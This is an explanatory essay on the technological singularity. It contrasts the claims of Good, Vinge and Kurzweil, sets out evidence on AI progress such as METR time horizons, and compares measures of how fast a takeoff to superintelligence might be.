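# The technological singularity: what its proponents claim, and how it differs from rapid but bounded AI progress

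## Where the word came from and what a reader needs to know about AI progress

The technological singularity is the idea that technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, will soon advance so fast that human affairs change beyond anyone's power to predict or control. The word entered the subject in 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who had died the year before. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* describes a conversation between the two about accelerating technology and the changes it brings to how people live. Ulam wrote that progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life in its familiar form could not continue.

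That is one sentence in a long memoir. Ulam does not date the conversation or mention computers in describing it. He also paraphrases it, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Later writers, chiefly I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, developed the idea into more definite claims, which differ from one another.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does everywhere around it. The simplest case is 1/x, which has an ordinary value for every x except zero and grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero. "Essential singularity" is a narrower term from the theory of functions of complex numbers. However close one looks to such a point, the function takes every possible value infinitely often, with at most one exception, instead of heading steadily for infinity. The textbook example is e^(1/z) near z = 0. Physicists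 use "singularity" for a place where a theory's equations give infinite answers. General relativity has one at the centre of a black hole, and most physicists take it as a sign that the theory fails there.

Two ideas came over with the word, then. One is a quantity that runs off to infinity at a definite date. The other is a point past which the usual methods of prediction stop working. They are separable, since the future could become unpredictable without anything becoming infinite, and Ulam's sentence contains only a version of the second. It suited its subject. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann forecast politics by a sort of "analytic continuation", the mathematician's technique for extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. Singularities are what block that technique. (The forecasts had a mixed record: von Neumann was mostly right about the Second World War, and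 wrong about a calamity he thought extremely likely soon after it.)

The present dispute is narrower than Ulam's sentence. It is about whether AI progress will keep speeding itself up without an early limit, or be fast but bounded. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each better system speeds up the making of the next, this process might continue without limit until AI is far beyond human ability, which would be an intelligence explosion. Or something might slow the process early, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas, and progress would then be fast, perhaps very fast, but bounded.

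### How AI systems improve

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. Language models first learn to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely.

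Developers can get a better model by using more computing power, or compute. To do this, they buy more and better chips and run them for longer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites Whitfill and colleagues for the figure that compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. It also argues that this growth cannot last much past 2030, because the next increases would cost trillions of dollars.

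AI also advances through better algorithms. A new network design or training method may match last year's capability with a third of the compute, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and multiply it by the growth in physical compute to get the growth in "effective compute". The same forum post estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If physical compute grows three- or fourfold a year, better algorithms contribute roughly another factor of three.

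Data is the remaining input. It includes text from the web, worked examples that experts write for training, and, increasingly, practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The best practice tasks are ones a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The supply of good human writing is finite, so developers also train models on material that other models have produced.

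Compute and algorithms both contribute to AI progress, but they differ in a way that matters to the dispute about the singularity. More compute requires factories and power stations, while better algorithms require people to think up changes and test them, and AI can already do some of that work.

### What AI researchers do all day

Most AI research is experimental work at a computer. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the training method would make a model learn faster. She writes the code, trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and watches both runs for crashes and odd readings. She usually finds bugs. She then has to decide whether the difference in results is real, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether the idea deserves a share of the company's chips, which her colleagues also want. Other staff build the tests that measure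 new models, clean the data, or write the inference code that runs a finished model cheaply for its users.

Coding agents, AI models that write and run programs by themselves, now do much of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use agents throughout the day, often several at once, and run more experiments than before. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system or release it. OpenAI adds that research has many possible bottlenecks, so the overall pace will probably rise less than the amount of code and the number of experiments.

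The agents also perform unevenly across the tasks they do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI figures from November showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference. An average over the whole job hides these differences, and one weak step can delay the rest.

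### Two yardsticks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Benchmarks wear out, because once the best models get nearly everything right the score can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The method comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

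1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Some models took both the older, easier tests and the newer, harder ones, so the fit can place models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The drawback is that the units mean nothing outside the scale. A model ten points higher is better, but nobody can tell from the difference what additional work it can do.

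The time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a more natural unit: human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

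P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would fail two times in three on tasks twice as long as its horizon, and to get 80% reliability a user would have to keep to tasks a quarter as long.

A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. People often misread it as how long a model can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the model can do any five-hour job. The human times come from people new to the problem, who are closer to freelance contractors than to employees who know the code, and models do worse when the task is messy or when a person judges the whole result.

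The growth has been steep all the same. These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks in January:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, minutes | Confidence interval, minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
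| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon's measured doubling time depends on the starting year. METR gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year. Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, since the older set gave 165 days since 2023. But the ECI, which METR does not produce, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

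People still disagree about how far to trust the chart. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, objected that equal steps on the chart don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both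 are tenfold gains.

Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR horizons from ECI scores and compared them with horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those horizons are extrapolated rather than measured, which weakens the comparison, but the method alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large gap. The slope of METR's line is a fairly solid measure of progress on test tasks, but how much that progress is worth in a working laboratory is much less certain.

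### What AI can do in December 2026

The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's tests have trouble measuring models this capable. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Anthropic put Claude's share of its new production code above 80% in June, as Ghosh reported in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026). Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the autumn before, with engineers approving the results, according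 to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Running a project takes more than writing its code, and Anthropic credits Claude with leading 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, and it implies that the number of primes below any given point strays only a little from a known estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)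 certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published no conventional paper with the proof, so mathematicians still have to extract the new ideas from the code.

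A proof is also the kind of work that best suits current training methods, because a machine can check it. Success in choosing a research direction is hard to define and may take months to show. To test this side of research, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Judgment lagged behind, with models scoring philosophical arguments less well than people did. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

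## Three different claims that share the name

How far such results support the idea of a singularity depends on which singularity someone means. I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, Vernor Vinge about a point past which people cannot predict, and Ray Kurzweil about technology that keeps speeding up its own development. Popular accounts combine these ideas, even though evidence for one may have no bearing on another and their strongest forms contradict one another.

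### Good's intelligence explosion

The oldest claim comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Much of the paper is a theory of the brain, because Good thought engineers would have to understand human thought better before they could build one. He also made a good guess that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

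The paper is famous for a short argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil left out that condition when he quoted the passage forty years later. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea to a 1959 paper by Good and quoted Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

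The modest form of the claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who counts himself among Good's followers, made a stronger claim that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction splits more than one other. If that average, k, is 0.9, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements in all, counting the first, before the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. Yudkowsky expected the process to run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and to produce superintelligence, meaning minds far more powerful than human ones, before it met any physical limit. The process need not follow a smooth curve or reach infinity.

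Good's case for the explosion rests on reasoning rather than data, and people still argue over whether his conclusion follows. One common objection is that thinking is not the bottleneck. In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, uses the title for the belief that intelligence solves problems by itself. He replies that people also have to run experiments, and a cleverer scientist cannot make a slow experiment finish sooner. AI research is less limited by this than medicine or physics because its experiments run on computers, but they still take chips and time. Yudkowsky himself later called the returns to reinvested thinking an open problem in a long paper on the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

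Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. It covers only machines that beat people at everything, but the loop depends on just one skill, designing better machines. A system that excelled at AI research but was bad at poetry could keep the loop going just as well. This is why automating AI research gets so much attention today, and why an intelligence explosion could in principle begin before any machine met Good's definition. Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion.

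### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, took over Good's runaway and drew a different lesson from it. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
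- A large computer network, perhaps together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware was Vinge's main evidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive within a few decades. He was most hopeful about work on networks and on the link between people and machines, which he called intelligence amplification. He reasoned that building on a human should be easier than starting from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. The first route has since advanced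 much faster than the others.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why such minds would put an end to prediction. Most animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran those mental trials at far higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". Vinge, a science fiction writer himself, reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology will really do, increasingly ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Stories they had once set millions of years ahead now seemed to belong just beyond the next few decades.

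Vinge did not think speed alone would make a mind incomprehensible. He called a human-level mind that ran very fast "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of experience, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Yudkowsky summarizes the stronger claim with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after it appears is absolutely unpredictable.

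The example does not go that far, since a spectator who has no idea what Deep Blue will play next can still predict that it will win. Kurzweil objected to Vinge's view on similar grounds, arguing that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. Vinge himself made several such predictions, for example that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than by speech and would copy and merge parts of themselves. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) took the milder position that what lies beyond is "less knowable" than what came before, and that nothing has to become infinite. This position is much easier to defend but hard to test, because it sets no threshold for how much less knowable the future has to be.

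Vinge was unusually open about how he might be wrong. In 1993 he wrote that without a singularity, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design. In 2005 he suggested, half in jest, that the best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of power would then add the same fixed improvement, so a millionfold increase, about twenty doublings, would add only twenty times that amount. The symptoms would include failures of large software projects and too little demand for the hardware chipmakers could supply. The rapid growth of training compute suggests that demand is not weak at present.

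### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition among other things, makes a claim about technology as a whole. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the last few did, and that they are wrong because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, for instance. In his simplest model, V is the computing power that a given sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

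V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first line makes computing power proportional to knowledge, and the second makes knowledge grow in proportion to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, or exponentially. Kurzweil added a second loop, in which success attracts more money and raises the growth rate.

His main evidence is the price of computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines, from the mechanical devices used in the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each kind of machine improved quickly until it neared its limits, and then another replaced it. The time it took for speed per thousand dollars to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

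He has since described the same record differently. In Science Friday's interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph means growth at a constant percentage rate, but in 2001 he had stressed that the line bent upwards. The interview figures rise from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion some eighty years later. That is an increase of about 19 quadrillion times (Kurzweil said 75 quadrillion), or a doubling every eighteen months on average. If the line is straight, the record supports steady growth rather than growth whose rate keeps rising.

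Kurzweil's core claim, as Yudkowsky put it, is that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The stronger claim is that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when particular inventions will arrive. Kurzweil's definition of the singularity has changed over the years. In 2001 he defined it as change so rapid that it would rupture human history. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that definition and added that the singularity would be the culmination of a merger between people and their technology. The 2024 sequel puts the merger first. In a passage Smith quotes, Kurzweil describes minds leaving "the enclosure of our skulls" and growing millions of times more intelligent, and calls this the core of his definition.

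Kurzweil has always held that growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to an unenhanced human. His stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that rule, successive blocks of twenty years' progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The blocks keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit, so the rule gives no date at which progress becomes infinite. Critics sometimes miss this. In *Appendix L*, Bess takes up Kurzweil's estimate that the first twenty years of progress would take fourteen years and the next twenty only seven, and argues that the reasoning soon becomes absurd if it continues. It would if the time halved at every step, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28 years, which would put infinite progress in 2028.

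A better objection concerns where the explosive part begins. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching "the knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis answered that an exponential has no knee, since it grows at the same percentage rate throughout. He plotted one exponential on several vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

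Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also argued that every natural exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the formula is nearly exponential, and the two do not differ by 15% until growth has reached 13% of the ceiling. From this and cases such as US oil production, Modis concluded that a trend already large enough to disrupt society can grow only about seven to fourteen times further.

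Kurzweil agrees that each particular technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, and he expects no physical limit to stop the whole sequence this century. Modis replied that a sequence of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with a ceiling of its own. Modis may well be right, but that wouldn't tell us whether this growth will end soon, and his own work gives little reason to trust early estimates of where a ceiling lies. When he fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century figures for world population, it levelled off at about 9 billion. When he fitted one to the figures since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, give or take up to 75%.

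### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart that runs from the origins of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line, with billions of years between the early events and a few decades or less between the latest. Kurzweil took this as a sign of one continuous acceleration, in which technology continues biological evolution.

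An obvious objection is that the line depends on which events Kurzweil chose. He responded by combining fifteen lists from other people and institutions, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The lists disagreed about details, which made the line thicker, but the trend remained.

Modis had collected that data, and he thinks less of it than Kurzweil does. The fifteenth list, though described as independent, was an average of thirteen of the others. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one without dates, so Modis added them. One came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole history of the universe and came with its own dates.

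Kurzweil can fairly answer the accusation that he picked events to suit his theory by pointing to his use of combined lists, but combining lists cannot remove a bias that all their compilers share. Modis suggested in 2012, as an afterthought, that one such bias is that people remember recent events better and see fewer important events the further back they look. Somebody had just told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it mattered as much as the internet.

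His own cleaned-up list of 28 milestones shows how much this could explain. From a hundred years ago back to ten billion, each tenfold stretch contains between two and four milestones, and usually three. There are three between 100 and 1,000 years ago, three between 1,000 and 10,000, and three between one billion and ten billion. Real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a compiler whose interest in the past faded steadily with distance. The line is also partly a result of arithmetic. If a milestone happened a thousand years ago and another has followed it, the gap between them cannot be more than a thousand years, so half of the chart has to be empty whatever happened in history.

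Forecasts might have settled the matter, since memory cannot distort events that have not happened yet. Modis extended the milestones in two ways. An exponential trend put the next milestone in 2009 and the one after it in 2015, with the gaps shrinking so fast that change would become infinite within a year of 2022. An S-curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. Infinite change did not occur, but the S-curve also looks doubtful if the AI systems of the past few years count as a milestone. Whether they count is a matter of judgment, which was also the problem with the original chart. The computing record is much better evidence for Kurzweil, because a machine's speed and price can be measured without judging which events were historically important.

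### Where the claims conflict

In 2007, Yudkowsky sorted claims about the singularity into three schools: Kurzweil's "accelerating change", Vinge's "event horizon" (after the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can be seen from outside) and Good's "intelligence explosion". The modest versions of these claims support one another. For example, accelerating technology could one day produce superhuman minds that are hard to predict and good at improving themselves.

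The strong versions of these claims cannot all be true. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computing past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. If Vinge's strong claim is true, she is guessing the behaviour of minds that she cannot predict. If the strong claim about an intelligence explosion is true, the old trend will have broken, because much faster designers will have replaced the human engineers who set its pace. Kurzweil's theory also includes self-improving machines, but he uses them to explain how technology can stay on its curve once change has become too fast for humans to manage, whereas Good's followers think such machines would make it leave the curve.

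An intelligence explosion does not require technology to advance along a smooth curve or the future to become unpredictable. It would still be an intelligence explosion if people could foresee every step, at least in outline. Good wrote that it would change society in "an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use, but his argument does not depend on either remark.

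Yudkowsky was more critical of two other uses of the word. In the newspaper version, some unspecified enormous event is coming and the people who expect it are cranks. The other use is an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He complained that this was a mere definition, with no argument or consequences. Applied to Modis's S-curve, it oddly places the singularity in the mid-1990s.

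### Three hard cases

The definitions come apart most clearly in situations that their authors did not have in mind.

| Case | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI arrives, then stops improving | No explosion | Depends on the passage | No |
| A century of steady exponential growth | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, if fast enough |
| Something other than AI changes the world beyond prediction | No | Only if it creates superhuman minds | Only if technology keeps accelerating |

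Suppose a laboratory builds a machine better than any person at all intellectual work, but neither the machine nor anyone else can improve on it. Good's ultraintelligent machine would exist without the explosion he expected it to cause. Kurzweil's curve would have flattened, although ordinary people's lives might still change a great deal. Whether this would count as Vinge's Singularity depends on which part of his paper we use. In one place he called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", a standard the machine meets. Further on he described the "intellectual runaway" the same way, and that never happens here. The first standard fits his argument about prediction better, since people would still be unable to follow the machine's thinking even if it never improved.

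Steady exponential growth is a harder case for Kurzweil's definition. An economy that grows by 2% a year for a century ends up about seven times as large, and nobody calls that a singularity. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months for a century, it rises by a factor of about 10²⁰, which is closer to what he means. Both curves are exponential, so his definition has to depend on the speed of growth and on how much human life changes. Growth at a constant rate has no special moment, so someone must also choose the threshold that fixes the date. Good's claim applies to neither case unless machines have begun to improve machines. Vinge considered this future too, and wrote that without superhuman minds it would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

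The last case depends on the cause. Genetic engineering that produced people far more intelligent than anyone now alive would satisfy Vinge, since biology was one of his four routes. It might also start a version of Good's loop if those people engineered still more intelligent ones, although Good wrote only about machines. Kurzweil would see it as part of the acceleration he describes, which includes biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as computing. In his 2005 talk, Vinge compared the singularity with printing, farming and fire, which changed the world in ways that nobody at the time could have foreseen. He thought the rise of humans among the animals was a closer match, because a new kind of mind had caused it. A nuclear war would also make the future very hard to predict, but it would fit none of the three claims.

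## How a fast takeoff differs from an intelligence explosion

A takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it takes. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, is one possible cause of a takeoff. A takeoff could also be fast for other reasons, and an intelligence explosion could start so gradually that for years it looked like ordinary progress. People often treat the two as one event because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion gives an obvious reason to expect a fast takeoff.

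A process that feeds on itself can be slow or fast, as the first man-made nuclear chain reaction shows. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi tested in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products, and without them the reaction would have died away. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how long each round of improvement takes as well as on how much it adds.

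People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with two other questions. The first is whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Smooth progress can be extremely fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where the height barely changes from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still very steep. The second is whether the takeoff happens inside one project or across the economy. One company could pull away from the rest over ten years, or the whole industry could advance together in one year.

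The vocabulary is confusing because it mixes speed with smoothness. Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one, but *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff could easily take less calendar time than a sudden one. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, defines a "hard takeoff" as both quick and sudden, and treats "FOOM" as more or less a synonym.

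### How to time a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the simplest measure of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarizes it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale does not classify takeoffs that last weeks. It also requires criteria for when a takeoff starts and ends, which AI Impacts notes are usually vague.

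Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more precise test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, against about 3% today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve growth about six times today's rate. It could well count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

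AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without having doubled earlier within a period four times as long, and found two. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when farming began, and probably had not done so in any earlier period of 24,000 years. The records for that period are sparse. If the estimates are roughly right, a fast takeoff by Christiano's test would be the first such event in five thousand years.

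Christiano's test can mislead because it measures AI through the economy. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* separates the part of the economy that AI drives from the rest, and points out that the AI part may be too small to notice until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3%. Starting from 100, total output is 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, but no earlier four-year period saw it double. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although AI grew at the same percentage rate throughout.

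Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measured capability instead. He estimated the time between when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and when it could do all of them, whether or not anyone actually used it for those tasks. Davidson guessed that doing all of the tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing the first 20%. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during that period, and possibly a hundredfold. At a steady fivefold a year, the 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years. It would take four years at tenfold, which is roughly the current rate, and two at a hundredfold.

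Davidson gave these probabilities, assuming that AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2100, and warned that they were not robust:

| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expects AI to automate its own research first, which makes the takeoff look faster in the economy. By the time AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, he expects it to be doing more than a fifth of AI research already, so it automates the remaining tasks sooner. He also gave a 15% chance of a takeoff in under a year even if progress has no jumps.

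Davidson's measure of takeoff ends at AI that matches human professionals, which is about where a takeoff in the strict sense begins. He guessed that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to slow down. The effect on the world could take much longer. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do them all, but about ten years for businesses to go from using it in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take a long time to spread, workers and companies that stand to lose would resist, and people would be wary of handing over important decisions.

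### Explosions without jumps and jumps without explosions

Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but still considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", according to AISafety.info. Such an explosion might begin with AI that does a fifth of the tasks in AI research and, by Davidson's cautious estimate, makes the work go about 1.3 times as fast. Better systems would then arrive a little sooner than they otherwise would, take on two-fifths of the tasks, and raise the speed to about 1.8 times. World output would double in four years and later in one, and the explosion would have no clear starting date.

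Christiano reasons that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before a good one. A slightly worse superintelligence would be nearly as useful as a real one, so it should transform the economy first, and a weaker kind of self-improvement should come before the strong kind. He still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

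A sudden jump could also happen without any self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky once expected AI to reach superintelligence by rewriting itself, but now thinks human engineers may produce large enough leaps by ordinary means before that begins. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario in which a few researchers, without needing help from AI, work on an algorithm that learns more as the human brain does. For years it manages only toy problems. Once they get the last parts right, the new system learns from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, and after at most 30 person-years of further work it outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

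Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us, yet people went on to invent farming and rockets. Christiano thinks the comparison is weak because evolution didn't select apes for scientific ability, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful and will therefore pass through useful intermediate stages. Yudkowsky replies that a small evolutionary change greatly increased ability anyway, so such steps exist. I think their existence isn't enough to establish Byrnes's conclusion.

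The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding it or that it would run on one graphics card.

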